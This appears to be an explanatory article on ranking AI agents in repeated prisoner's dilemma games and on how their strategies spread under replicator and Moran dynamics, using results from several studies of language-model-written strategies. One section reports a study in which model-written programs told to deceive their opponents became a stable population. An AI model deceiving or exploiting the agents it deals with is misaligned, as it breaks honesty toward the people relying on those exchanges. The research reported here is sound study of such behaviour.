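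To compare fields of different sizes, they scaled each strategy's rank from 0 (first) to 1 (last) and took the median across the tournaments it played in. Their main results use only tournaments where the chances of flipping and ending were both at most 10%.

| Tournament | Best strategy | Median place |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed length, no errors | Evolved HMM 5 | 0.007 |
| Fixed length, errors | DBS | 0 |
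| Random ending, no errors | Evolved FSM 16 | 0 |
| Random ending, errors | Raider | 0.022 |

No strategy did well everywhere. In the fixed-length tournaments without errors, tit for tat's median place was about a third of the way down the ranking (0.34), according to *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020), an earlier analysis of the same simulations.

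The winners also depended on which tournaments were counted. Grumpy did best over the full range of error rates, MEM2 did best when error rates were below 50%, and DBS did best when they were 10% or less. Grumpy had benefited from tournaments in which errors reversed most moves. Always defect came second over the full range of ending chances (the chance that a match ends after each round), where matches averaged less than two rounds in about half of the tournaments. When the ending chance was below 10%, always defect fell out of the top fifteen and grim trigger was in the top ten.

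Glynatsi and colleagues then looked for properties that successful strategies shared. The winners tended not to defect first when matches were long or free of errors. They retaliated readily in short matches and forgave more when errors could flip moves. Many took advantage of weak opponents, against Axelrod's advice not to be envious, and many were complex, against his advice not to be too clever. In most types of tournament, the winner's cooperation rate was close to the average of its field, so an agent's cooperation rate alone is a poor guide to how it will rank elsewhere.

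The success of complex strategies should be interpreted cautiously. Ten of the top fifteen strategies in the fixed-length tournaments without errors came from *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017). Harper, Knight and colleagues had trained them against more than 170 opponents, largely from the same library as the tournament strategies, so Glynatsi and colleagues expected them to do well. Two others in the top fifteen had access to the match length and defected in the last two rounds. All 45,600 results also measure only short-run performance, since no strategy gained copies after doing well in a tournament.

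Even a large library gives some kinds of behaviour more weight than others. Glynatsi and Knight discovered only afterwards that two of their 195 strategies, EasyGo and Fool Me Forever, were the same. Entrants can also create duplicates on purpose. In the 2004 tournament, a team from Southampton University submitted 60 programs that recognised one another and worked together to raise one member's score, and three of them took the top three places.

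### Deviation ratings

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ranking that extra copies of an agent cannot change. To illustrate the idea behind it, a coordinator could assign agents to two users by drawing from a list of pairs, each with a fixed weight. Each user can accept whichever agent is drawn or insist on the same agent every time. If neither user would gain by insisting on one agent, the weights form a coarse correlated equilibrium.

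Write G(i, j) for the score of agent i against agent j, and σ(i, j) for the weight of that pair. The rating of agent a is what a user would gain on average by insisting on it:

rating(a) = Σ σ(i, j) × [G(a, j) − G(i, j)].

The method chooses the weights that make the largest of these gains as small as possible. It fixes the ratings of the agents at this largest value, then repeats the step for the rest. Ratings are never above zero, and the best agents have ratings closest to zero. Adding a copy of an agent lets the coordinator divide the same weight in more ways but doesn't change any rating.

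For the three-strategy table, the coordinator assigns one user always cooperate and the other always defect about 60% of the time, and assigns both tit for tat about 40% of the time. A user who accepts the coordinator's draw averages 27 points. A user who insists on always defect or on tit for tat would average 23.7, and one who insists on always cooperate would average 20.9. The ratings are therefore −3.3 for always defect and tit for tat, which tie for first place, and −6.0 for always cooperate.

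Such ties are common. When Marris and colleagues applied the method to a 2024 language model benchmark with 18 tasks, four models tied for first place because each was strong on different tasks. They argue that ranking such models requires a further assumption about which tasks matter. A tester who has to pick one agent will need to make that assumption.

Deviation ratings avoid the assumption of a uniform field, but they use no starting population and no rule for how users switch agents, so they cannot show which agents will still be in use later. Their weights match always cooperate with always defect while keeping both away from tit for tat. This matching requires a coordinator, so copying among users who choose independently would not produce it. The ratings put always defect level with tit for tat, even though copying eventually eliminates always defect from an evenly split population.

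## Letting successful agents spread

A tournament ranking applies to one fixed field of agents. If users drop low-scoring agents and take up high-scoring ones, the field changes, and every agent's score changes with it. The simplest way to work out where this leads is the replicator rule. In each generation,

new share = old share × the type's average score ÷ the population's average score.

A type's share of the population grows if it scores above the population average and shrinks if it scores below. Suppose always cooperate, always defect and tit for tat start with equal shares and earn the scores in the three-strategy table. Always defect averages 24.7 points against a population average of 22.6, so its share grows by about 9%, from 33.3% to 36.5%. Tit for tat rises to 34.0% and always cooperate falls to 29.6%. The next generation plays against this new mix, so all three averages must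 be recalculated.

Taylor and Jonker introduced the idea in 1978, according to *Multiplicative weights in monotropic games* (2014), in a version where shares change continuously instead of once per generation. The original subject was biology, but Axelrod lists ways the same thing can happen among people. Someone may try several strategies and keep the one that works, copy a more successful person, or lose a position because of a poor strategy. Tewolde and colleagues envision a similar process for AI agents, in which users move to the models that perform better.

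### Four starting mixes

The table follows the three strategies from four starting mixes. Each cell gives the percentages of always cooperate, always defect and tit for tat, in that order.

| Start | Generation 5 | Generation 10 | Generation 20 | Eventual winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3 / 33.3 / 33.3 | 17.7 / 40.6 / 41.6 | 13.5 / 20.6 / 66.0 | 13.8 / 0.4 / 85.8 | Tit for tat |
| 70 / 10 / 20 | 42.1 / 40.5 / 17.4 | 5.8 / 78.0 / 16.2 | 0.2 / 17.7 / 82.2 | Tit for tat |
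| 79 / 10 / 11 | 38.3 / 53.2 / 8.5 | 0.5 / 93.2 / 6.3 | 0.0 / 93.2 / 6.8 | Tit for tat |
| 80 / 10 / 10 | 37.7 / 54.6 / 7.6 | 0.4 / 94.2 / 5.5 | 0.0 / 95.1 / 4.9 | Always defect |

In the run that starts from equal shares, tit for tat already earns slightly more than always defect in generation 2, but it takes three more generations to become the most common type. Someone who looks only at which type is most common will notice tit for tat's advantage late.

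When 70% of the agents start as always cooperate, the most common type changes twice. It is always cooperate up to generation 5, always defect from generation 6 to 17, and tit for tat from generation 18. The defectors peak at just under 80% of the population in generation 11. Tit for tat outscores them from generation 10, so for eight generations the most common type scores less than tit for tat. The population's average score falls from 28.4 points to 11.7 in generation 12, close to the 10 points of universal defection. Someone who stopped the test there would conclude that cooperation had collapsed, but the average then climbs back towards 30.

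If 80% of the agents start with always cooperate and only 10% with tit for tat, cooperation does collapse, and always defect takes over permanently. The extra cooperators help the defectors early on, and by the time the cooperators are gone, too few tit-for-tat players remain to support each other.

How many would be enough? Let t be the share of tit for tat once every other agent always defects. Tit for tat then averages 30t + 9(1−t) points, and always defect averages 14t + 10(1−t). Tit for tat is ahead if

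16t > 1 − t, or t > 1/17.

That is about 5.9%, the same one in 17 that made grim trigger worth playing in the fixed ten-round match, because the four scores involved are the same. For matches that last n rounds on average, the threshold is 1/(2n−3), which is one in five when n is 4 and one in 397 when n is 200. Longer matches therefore make it much easier for a few reciprocators to displace defectors.

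Axelrod gives a slightly lower threshold of one in 21 for the same payoffs and δ of 0.9. He assumes that a small cluster of tit-for-tat players meet each other in a share p of their matches, while the defectors almost never meet them. The defectors then get 10 points, and the cluster does better if 30p + 9(1−p) > 10. If everyone meets everyone, defectors also meet tit-for-tat players and earn 14 points from them, which raises the threshold to one in 17. Newcomers in Axelrod's cluster can therefore be a tiny part of the population as long as they meet each other often enough, but in a fully mixed population tit for tat needs 5.9% of all agents.

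### Rest points and basins

A rest point is a mix that the replicator rule leaves unchanged, because all the types present earn the same score. A population of only defectors is a rest point, and so is any mix of just tit for tat and always cooperate, where everyone earns 30. The mix of 1/17 tit for tat and 16/17 always defect is also a rest point, but it is unstable, because tit for tat grows if its share is slightly above 1/17 and dies out if its share is slightly below.

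Whether a few defectors can spread depends on the mix of cooperative strategies. If always cooperate has a share c and the rest play tit for tat, a rare defector earns 50c + 14(1−c) points, which is more than the cooperators' 30 when c is above 4/9. The run from equal shares ends with about 14% always cooperate, so a few defectors would die out there. But nothing in the rule holds the share at 14%, and chance can move it.

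The basin of attraction of an outcome is the set of starting mixes that lead to it. The starting mixes in the last two rows of the table differ by only one percentage point but lie in different basins. In generation 10, defectors make up 93.2% of the population in one run and 94.2% in the other. From 79/10/11, tit for tat doesn't overtake always defect until generation 46. From 80/10/10, tit for tat doesn't fall below 1% until generation 54. Someone who saw only the first 20 generations would say that defection had won in both runs.

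A single run therefore shows only what happens from its own starting mix. Testers often start with equal shares because they seem neutral, but there is no particular reason to expect that the population an agent is released into will resemble that mix. A tester can rerun the formula from hundreds of other mixes with very little computation, because the matches don't have to be played again.

### HARRINGTON and the programs it exploited

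Axelrod used the replicator rule to simulate the 63 programs from his second tournament. He started all the programs with equal shares and reused their tournament scores in every generation. The shares of the eleven lowest-ranked programs halved within five generations. By generation 50, the bottom third had almost disappeared and most of the middle third had begun to lose share.

HARRINGTON, which had finished eighth, was the only program in the top fifteen that would defect first. In the simulation it grew for about 200 generations along with the other successful programs, but much of its success came from exploiting weaker programs. As those died out, its share began to fall, and by generation 1,000 it was extinct. Tit for tat never lost the lead and was still growing faster than any other program at generation 1,000, so the final figures describe a population that was still changing.

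HARRINGTON could have won the original tournament with some luck. In 25,000 reruns by Knight and colleagues, it came first about 2.3% of the time and occasionally averaged 2.9 points a round, more than tit for tat's average. They did not rerun the simulation of later generations, so their results don't show whether HARRINGTON's extinction also depended on the scores from one particular tournament.

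Axelrod concluded from this case that, in general, a strategy that does well only against weak strategies eventually destroys the basis of its own success. Binmore accepts this for a population of always cooperate, always defect and tit for tat, but objects that it doesn't hold for exploiters in general. His counterexample is tat for tit, which is win-stay lose-shift with a defection in the first round. It keeps defecting against any player that doesn't retaliate. When two tat for tit players meet, both defect in the first round, then switch to cooperation and keep cooperating.

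The scores for a δ of 0.9 show why this makes a difference. Tat for tit gets 50 points from always cooperate, just as always defect does, but it gets 28 against itself, while always defect gets only 10 against itself. Against tit for tat it falls into a three-round cycle and gets 21.8 points, while tit for tat gets 18.3. If tat for tit replaces always defect in the three-strategy population, it takes over when all three start with equal shares, and it remains dominant after the unconditional cooperators have gone. If only tit for tat and tat for tit are present, tat for tit needs a share of about 46% to win, and below that it dies out. HARRINGTON therefore died out because it lost the programs it exploited and also scored too little against those that remained. A tester who finds an exploitative agent near the top of a ranking can check for this weakness by looking at its scores against itself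 and against the other leading agents.

The starting mix mattered for tit for tat as well. Binmore reports that in Linster's rerun of the simulation, tit for tat was the most common survivor but made up only a little more than a sixth of the population. When Linster systematically varied the starting mix of the 63 programs, tit for tat ended up the most common in only about a quarter of cases. When he replaced the 63 programs with the 26 simplest possible ones, grim trigger ended up with more than half of the population from a wide variety of starting mixes.

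### Six language models in CoopEval

Tewolde and colleagues applied a version of the replicator rule to their six language models' payoffs in four dilemmas: a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game about investing money with another player, and a traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers are tempted to undercut each other's price. They compared the average payoff in an evenly mixed population with the average after 1,000 steps of the rule.

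On their scale, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The overall figures in the last row are theirs, and the other rows show their results for each game, converted to the same scale.

| Game | Single round, equal shares | Single round, after 1,000 steps | Repeated, equal shares | Repeated, after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
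| Public goods | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| All four | 0.072 | 0.021 | 0.587 | 0.992 |

Letting successful agents spread lowers payoffs in single rounds and raises them in repeated games. In single rounds, GPT-4o was the only model that still cooperated often. It scored worst and lost its share of the population, which left the other models with nobody to exploit. In repeated games, the models that cooperated with each other grew as a share of the population, so towards the end they mostly played each other.

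Most of the increase in the repeated games comes from the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. In both, the evenly mixed population got only about a third of the possible gain from cooperation. After 1,000 steps, the four games look almost the same, but someone who ran only the tournament would have concluded that repetition worked well in two games and poorly in the other two.

The ranking of the models changed most clearly in the repeated public goods game. When each model had an equal share of the population, Qwen-30B came third with 1.163 points and the reasoning version of Gemini 3 Flash came fifth with 1.157, a gap well within the margin of error. Their scores were this close because both models spent so many of their matches with partners that didn't cooperate. Against the final population, Gemini came second with 1.493 points and Qwen-30B came last with 1.237.

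These final scores are what each model would earn against the final population, even if the model itself has almost disappeared from it. A model with a respectable score may therefore have no users left.

Qwen-30B's drop from second-best to second-worst in the public goods game with agreed payments comes from a single run. Averaged over the three repeats of this game, the model fell only from first to third. The averages are also uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did worst in both rankings, had an initial score of 0.85 with a margin of error of 0.62.

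The results also come from a single starting mix, in which all six models were equally common. Universal defection remains an equilibrium of the repeated games, as Tewolde and colleagues point out, so the near-perfect cooperation at the end does not show that cooperation would win from every starting mix. With their prisoner's dilemma payoffs and a δ of 0.8, tit for tat could spread among defectors only if it made up more than a quarter of the population. None of the six models defected throughout the repeated games, which may be why the rule led to cooperation so reliably.

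### How the formula magnifies small differences

Tewolde and colleagues used a variant called exponential weights instead of dividing each score by the average. It multiplies each type's share by e raised to 0.1 times its score, then rescales the shares so that they add up to one. For small steps the two methods are nearly the same, because e raised to a small number x is close to 1 + x.

Over 1,000 steps, though, small differences in score accumulate. If one model keeps a lead of 0.05 points over another, its share relative to the other grows by a factor of e⁵, or about 150. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the margins of error on the models' average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.07, so a lead that small could come from a few odd moves in three repeats. The formula doesn't account for this error, so it can nearly eliminate a model whose score is statistically tied with another's.

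Errors in measured payoffs matter most near the boundary of a basin. In the three-strategy table, two defectors get 10 points each. If a tester measured 10.5 instead, tit for tat would seem to need 8.6% of the population rather than 5.9%, and the run from 79/10/11 would end in defection. With three matches per pairing and a separate random length for each match, the standard error on this score is about 5.5 points. As with rankings, a tester can resample the recorded matches, then rerun the replicator rule on each resampled payoff table and count how often each type survives.

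The choice of formula can also decide the winner. Suppose a population starts with 75% always cooperate, 10% always defect and 15% tit for tat. Tit for tat eventually wins if each generation divides the total match scores by their average, but always defect wins if each generation applies exponential weights to the same scores at a rate of 0.1. In the second case, the defectors grow so fast in the first few steps that tit for tat falls below its threshold before the cooperators run out. Tewolde and colleagues used average payoffs per round instead of match totals. In the ten-round example, that would make the exponential steps a tenth as large and keep the two formulas much closer together.

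The difference can be more extreme in other games. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) compares three step-by-step rules in congestion games, where an option becomes less attractive as more players choose it. The rule that models biological selection always settled down. Exponential weights almost inevitably became chaotic as the steps grew larger, although the continuous version of the replicator rule settles down in all of these games. Endless fluctuation in a simulation can therefore come from the step size, and a tester can check this by repeating the run with smaller steps.

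Dividing by the average has a different weakness, because the results depend on where the scores start. If a tester adds 100 points to every match score, no agent's incentives change, but in the first generation from equal shares, the shares move less than a fifth as far. Axelrod notes that his simulation is the only part of his book that depends on the payoffs in this way. The "200 generations" of HARRINGTON's growth therefore depend partly on the scale of the payoffs and can't be converted into weeks or product releases. With exponential weights, adding a constant changes nothing, but doubling all the scores doubles the effective rate, which doesn't happen when dividing by the average.

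### Agents that read each other's programs

In the studies described so far, an agent can learn about another only from its moves. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) examines agents that can also read each other's code. The language model Kimi-K2 wrote a program to play a ten-round game, and each program received its opponent's code before choosing its moves. After each game, the model could study the opponent's last program and write a new one of its own. Each pairing had ten independent runs, with ten rewrites in each.

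The researchers compared three types of agent, which differed only in their instructions. One type had to maximise its payoff. The cooperative type had to do so without deceiving or exploiting its opponent, and the deceptive type could mislead opponents through its code. They put the average payoff for each pairing into a table and applied the continuous replicator rule, under which a type grows according to the difference between its score and the average. The continuous version also works when scores are negative, as they can be in one of the two games.

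That game was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and collect coins of two colours. A player gains a point for taking a coin of their own colour and loses two when the other player takes a coin of that colour. Whatever the starting mix of the three types, the cooperative and deceptive agents died out, leaving only payoff maximisers.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma had two stable outcomes: a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive ones. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperative agents did better here than in the Coin Game because programs similar to tit for tat are effective and easy to write, while the Coin Game also requires spatial planning. In individual matches, deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, and all types generally earned the most against cooperative agents. Yet once deceptive agents are common enough,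 the other types can't displace them.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner do not report the sizes of the two basins, so their result shows that cooperation can last among agents that read each other's code, but not how likely it is from a realistic start. Their analysis also treats each instruction as a type with fixed payoffs. In the experiment, the programs written under these instructions kept changing, and in the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler over time. If the payoffs changed too, averages over all ten rewrites would not describe the agents that compete in later generations.

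### Types that are missing and types that are rare

Like any rule based only on copying, the replicator rule cannot introduce a new type. Axelrod called his simulation "ecological" for this reason, and reserved "evolutionary" for processes in which new strategies can appear. In the ten-round games of Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, for example, a program that defected only in the last round would gain against ordinary tit for tat. It might gain nothing against programs that read its code, but only an experiment that included it could settle this.

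The rule also never completely removes a type that starts above zero. In the run from 70/10/20, always cooperate falls below 0.2% of the population and still persists, which makes sense for a population of millions. Among the twelve agents of the 2025 study by Willis and colleagues, the smallest possible share above zero is 8.3%, so tit for tat could not fall to 6.3% and then recover, as it does from 79/10/11. Even among 100 agents, the populations that start from 79/10/11 and 80/10/10 would differ by only one tit-for-tat player. Rounded to whole players, they would still differ by one in generation 10, with six in the first and five in the second. One agent that happened to copy the wrong neighbour could therefore move the population from one basin to the other.

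## Adding chance: small populations and the time to takeover

The Moran process is a standard model of a small population in which luck can change the outcome. Patrick Moran introduced it in genetics in 1958, and biologists later adapted it to games, where an agent's success depends on who else is in the population. The population has a fixed size N, and each step has three parts:

1. Every agent plays every other agent and adds up its points.
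2. One agent gains a copy. An agent with twice as many points as another has twice the chance.
3. The copy replaces a random agent, whatever that agent's score.

A low scorer can therefore be copied, and a high scorer can be replaced. Each step replaces only one agent, so a population of twelve needs twelve steps to make twelve replacements.

### Why every run ends with one type

Once all the agents are of one type, every copy is of that type too, so the population can't change unless mutation introduces another type. *Fixation, transient landscape and diffusion's dilemma in stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Zhou and Qian, 2011) points out that these single-type populations are the only absorbing states, and that every mixed population is transient. As long as all scores are above zero, a lucky streak can always let one type replace the other within N steps. By the gambler's argument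 from the first section, a takeover that always has some chance of happening soon must happen eventually.

The replicator rule doesn't guarantee that one type will take over, since it leaves a mixture of tit for tat and always cooperate unchanged. In a Moran process, the shares of the two types change at random until one type is gone. Biologists call this random change drift.

When all N agents score the same, each is equally likely to be the one whose descendants eventually fill the population. A lone agent of a new type therefore has a 1/N chance of taking over, and a type that starts with i agents has a chance of i/N, its starting share. A type that takes over more often than this neutral baseline has an advantage, and one that takes over less often has a disadvantage.

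### The chance of a takeover

When scores differ, let f be the average score of type A and g the average score of type B. Both depend on j, the current number of A agents. A's number rises if an A gains the copy and a B disappears, and falls if the reverse happens. A fall is g/f times as likely as a rise, because the numbers of agents of each type affect both events equally and cancel out. Multiply these ratios together from j = 1 up to j = k:

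q(k) = g(1)/f(1) × g(2)/f(2) × … × g(k)/f(k), with q(0) = 1.

The chance that A takes over from i agents is then

[q(0) + q(1) + … + q(i−1)] / [q(0) + q(1) + … + q(N−1)].

If f and g are always equal, every q is 1 and the formula gives i/N. *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations* (Altrock and Traulsen, 2009) derives the same formula for any process in which a type gains or loses at most one agent per step.

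The previous section ended with two populations of 100, one starting with six tit-for-tat players and the other with five. The replicator rule sent the first to cooperation and the second to defection. If we treat all the other players as always defect, the formula gives tit for tat a 31% chance of taking over in the Moran process from six players and a 25% chance from five. The chance is 55% from ten players and 93% from twenty. Instead of a sharp boundary between two basins, there is a chance of takeover that rises gradually with tit for tat's initial share, and the rise is steeper in larger populations.

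A lone tit-for-tat player among 99 defectors has nobody to cooperate with and scores less than they do. Its strategy still has a 4.2% chance of taking over the population, more than four times the 1% chance of a strategy that scores the same as the others. This can happen because a few lucky copies can bring tit for tat to eight players, and from there it outscores the defectors. The replicator rule leaves out chance, so under it a lone tit-for-tat player could never take over.

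### Twelve agents with Claude's strategies

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. With the plainest of three prompts, the default, the aggressive and cooperative strategies earned these average payoffs per round:

| | Against aggressive | Against cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.000 | 1.893 |
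| Cooperative | 1.890 | 2.982 |

The cooperative strategies earn more against both kinds of opponent. Claude's aggressive strategies never cooperate with each other, but they cooperate with cooperative partners in about 30% of rounds. Those partners evidently retaliate enough to make steady defection unattractive.

Suppose a population has eight cooperative agents and four aggressive ones. The cooperative agents earn an average of 2.58 a round against their eleven opponents, and the aggressive ones earn 1.65. The next copy has a 76% chance of being cooperative and a one-in-three chance of replacing an aggressive agent. The number of cooperative agents therefore rises by one in 25% of steps and stays the same in 59%, but it falls by one in the other 16% despite their large payoff advantage.

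Now take a lone cooperative agent among eleven aggressive ones. It earns 1.890 a round and they average 1.081, so the first ratio g/f is 0.572. The ratio rises slowly as cooperative agents spread, reaching 0.657 when one aggressive agent is left. The twelve q values add up to 2.419, and q(11) is 0.0051. This gives

- a lone cooperative agent a chance of 1/2.419, or 41.3%, of taking over;
- a lone aggressive agent a chance of 0.0051/2.419, or 0.21%.

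A neutral agent would have a 1/12, or 8.3%, chance of taking over. The cooperative agent is five times as likely to take over, and the aggressive agent is about one-fortieth as likely. The cooperative agent still fails more often than not, because a random removal can eliminate it before it has any copies. A larger population wouldn't help much. Antal and Scheuring's *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* shows that, as the population grows, the chance for a type with this kind of advantage approaches a limit below one, which is 47% for these payoffs.

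These chances also depend on how strongly scores affect copying. Many models set an agent's fitness, which determines its chance of gaining a copy, to 1 − w + w × payoff, where w is the strength of selection. At w = 1 only the payoff counts, as in the calculation above, and at w = 0 scores make no difference. With Claude's payoffs and w = 1, aggressive agents that start with four of the twelve places take over in 1.8% of runs, and those that start with eight take over in 13.0%. At w = 0.1, those figures become 23% and 55%, even though the matches are the same. A tester can't work out the right value of w from the matches, because it depends on how closely users follow scores when they choose an agent.

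### How long a takeover takes

An unlikely takeover is not necessarily slow. With Claude's payoffs, a lone cooperative agent that takes over the population needs 98 steps on average. A lone aggressive agent almost never takes over, but when it does, it also needs 98 steps on average.

Antal and Scheuring proved that the two average times are equal for any payoffs and any population size. Reversing any sequence of steps that leads from one A agent to a population of only A gives a sequence of the same length that leads from one B agent to a population of only B. The two sequences can have very different probabilities, but the ratio of those probabilities is the same for every such pair, so it cancels out of the average. The payoffs therefore affect how often each type wins, but they can't make one type's successful takeovers faster on average than the other's.

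Antal and Scheuring judge whether a takeover is fast by comparing it with the neutral case, in which a successful lone agent needs N(N−1) steps on average, or 132 steps for twelve agents. They found that takeover in large populations is fast if at least one of the two strategies is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a population playing it can resist a few newcomers of the other type. The time then grows roughly as N times the logarithm of N. If neither strategy can resist the other, the stable outcome is a mixture of both, and takeover is slow because the time grows exponentially with N.

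The table compares Claude's payoffs and the neutral case with an invented game in which each type earns 2 against the other type and 1 against its own. The rarer type always earns more in that game, so selection pushes the population back towards an even split.

| Average steps for a successful takeover by a lone agent | 12 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's payoffs | 98 | about 1,650 |
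| No difference in payoffs | 132 | 9,900 |
| Each type does better against the other | 231 | about 1.7 billion |

The slow case takes little more than twice as long as the fast one with twelve agents, but about a million times as long with 100.

Tit for tat and always defect can each resist a few newcomers, so when one does replace the other, the takeover is fast. But the chance that a lone newcomer succeeds shrinks exponentially as the population grows. In a large population, a tester might wait practically forever for defectors to take over from cooperators, then see it happen within a short stretch of the run.

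### Mixtures that outlast the run

In the slow case, a mixture is formally transient but can last longer than anyone could run the simulation. A tester then sees the quasi-stationary distribution, which gives the probability of each possible mixture given that no type has taken over yet. Zhou and Qian approximate it by removing the two single-type populations from the model and calculating how the process divides its time among the remaining mixtures.

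In the invented game with 100 agents, this distribution centres on 50 agents of each type, with a standard deviation of about nine. A tester who looked at random moments would find between 32 and 68 agents of a given type about 95% of the time. Assaf and Mobilia (2010), in *Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games*, describe how such a mixture ends. Once the population has settled into it, the chance of finding n agents of one type at time t is about

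π(n) × e^(−t/τ),

where π(n) is the quasi-stationary distribution and τ is the average time to takeover. The shape of the distribution stays the same while the chance that the mixture still exists slowly shrinks.

With a τ of 1.7 billion steps, a run of a million steps has about a 0.06% chance of ending in a takeover. After a million steps without a takeover, the expected remaining wait is the same as it was at the start. Assaf and Mobilia also found that once the population has settled into the mixture, the starting numbers no longer affect which type eventually wins. For a run like this, the typical mixture is a far more useful result than the eventual winner.

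Small populations create the opposite problem. With twelve agents, the same game goes from an even split to a single type in about 197 steps on average, compared with 94 under pure drift. Every run quickly ends with a single type, although the two types would coexist almost indefinitely in a population of 100. Before applying a twelve-agent result to a larger population, a tester should check whether each type earns more against the other than the other earns against itself.

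The published payoffs for AI agents pass this check, at least for aggressive and cooperative strategies in matches without errors. For every model and prompt in the studies by Willis and colleagues (2025) and Zúñiga Bolívar, aggressive agents earn less against cooperative agents than cooperative agents earn against each other. A cooperative population can therefore resist a few aggressive newcomers, and takeovers between the two are the fast kind.

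### Takeovers among strategies written by language models

Willis and colleagues had each model write 25 strategies for each of the three attitudes. Each agent in the Moran process has an attitude and draws one of that attitude's 25 strategies at random for every match. Matches last 1,000 rounds, and each run starts with either four agents of each attitude or eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents. Willis and colleagues ran each condition 100 times.

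Zúñiga Bolívar used the same design for four newer models, with 500 runs per condition. The extra runs reduce the sampling error. If a share p of n runs ends in a certain way, the standard error of that share is √(p(1−p)/n). For a share near 50%, that is 5 percentage points with 100 runs and 2.2 with 500. For a share of 2%, it is 0.6 points with 500 runs.

The formula for two types doesn't strictly apply to three attitudes. *Fixation probabilities for the Moran process with three or more strategies* (2018) explains that with three or more types, the exact chances of takeover come from a large system of linear equations. Twelve agents of three types can form only 91 different populations, so a computer could easily solve the equations, but both studies relied on simulation.

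A shortcut is to treat neutral agents as cooperative and apply the two-type formula. The next table compares the results for three cases with the reported shares of aggressive takeovers. The Qwen3-Max case comes from Zúñiga Bolívar's later study of four Chinese models, *Not a Monolith* (2026).

| | From 4 aggressive: formula | Reported | From 8 aggressive: formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
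| Claude Sonnet 4.6, default prompt | 1.8% | 2% | 13.0% | 12% |
| Qwen3-Max, default prompt | 1.0% | 1% | 19.9% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prose prompt | 16% | 19% | 56% | 60% |
| Neutral baseline | 33% | | 67% | |

All six reported figures are within two standard errors of the values the formula predicts. For types like these, a tester can estimate the outcome from a small payoff table before running a simulation, then try other starting numbers or population sizes with almost no extra computation.

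### Claude's 2/49/49 split

From an equal start, Claude's default strategies ended in an aggressive population in 2% of runs, a cooperative one in 49% and a neutral one in 49%. The 2% figure is strong evidence because it is 31 points below the 33% baseline, with a standard error of 0.6 points.

The other two figures provide very little information about cooperative and neutral strategies, because these strategies play almost alike. Both cooperate in at least 99% of rounds with each other and with their own kind, and in just under 30% of rounds with aggressive agents. Willis and colleagues saw the same similarity in the older models, where both kinds of strategy usually opened with cooperation and then played something close to tit for tat.

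Once the aggressive agents are gone, drift alone determines whether cooperative or neutral agents take over. With Claude's payoffs, four aggressive agents out of twelve die out after a little under 60 steps on average. If the remaining agents are then evenly split between cooperative and neutral, it takes another 94 steps on average for one type to disappear. A large part of a run can therefore consist of drift between these two types, with payoffs having little effect on the outcome.

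Zúñiga Bolívar finds that ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt end most often in a cooperative population. Claude's default strategies are one of the two exceptions, because 4 more of their 500 runs ended neutral than cooperative. If each non-aggressive run were a coin toss between the two attitudes, the typical gap would be about 22 runs. Reporting that 98% of these runs ended without aggressive agents would be more informative.

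A wider gap in the older results may also be due to chance. With GPT-4o's default prompt, Willis and colleagues found that 53% of runs ended cooperative and 33% ended neutral, although the two attitudes earned almost identical payoffs. With 100 runs, coin tosses would produce a gap that large about once in 25 tries, and the study reports 24 such splits.

Sometimes the two attitudes do differ. When GPT-5.4 Mini criticised and revised its own strategies, 70% of runs ended cooperative and 26% neutral, a gap about ten times what coin tosses would typically produce. The cooperative strategies earned 2.846 a round against each other but only 2.305 against neutral ones. The payoff table shows which of these splits need an explanation beyond chance.

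### How the starting numbers change the result

Gemini 3.1 Pro's prose strategies came from a prompt that described the dilemma as a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation. Aggressive agents took over in 19% of runs from an equal start and in 60% when they began with eight of the twelve places. The second figure alone might make the model's aggressive strategies look highly successful.

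The 19% is 14 points below its neutral baseline of 33% (standard error 1.8 points), and the 60% is 7 points below its neutral baseline of 67% (standard error 2.2 points). Aggressive agents therefore did worse from both starts than drift alone would predict. Much of the rise from 19% to 60% comes from giving them more of the starting places.

The payoffs explain why the disadvantage is smaller from the second start. Against aggressive agents, Gemini's aggressive strategies earn 2.009 a round and its cooperative ones only 1.702. If neutral agents are again counted as cooperative, cooperative agents outscore aggressive ones only when they make up at least four of the twelve. The second start has exactly four, so they begin barely ahead and fall behind if they lose one. Claude's cooperative strategies are ahead at every mix, which is why its aggressive agents took over in only 12% of runs even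 when they started with eight of the twelve places.

With GPT-4o's default strategies, aggressive agents that started with eight places took over in 66% of runs, and Willis and colleagues concluded that they had neither an advantage nor a disadvantage. The two-type formula gives about 60% for these payoffs. With a standard error of almost 5 points, 100 runs are too few to distinguish a modest disadvantage from none.

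### When moves can flip

Both studies also ran matches in which each move had a 10% chance of flipping. With these errors, aggressive takeovers for Claude's default strategies rose from 2% to 24% when the starting split was equal, and from 12% to 60% when aggressive agents began with eight places. Zúñiga Bolívar describes errors as pushing populations towards aggression.

The baselines suggest a different reading for most of these results. From an equal start, errors brought the aggressive share closer to 33% for all twelve combinations of model and prompt. This would happen if errors made the attitudes' payoffs more alike, so that drift had more influence on the outcome. Willis and colleagues did find that payoff gaps tended to be smaller with errors. Aggressive agents would then take over more often because their disadvantage had shrunk, even though they had gained no advantage over the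 other attitudes.

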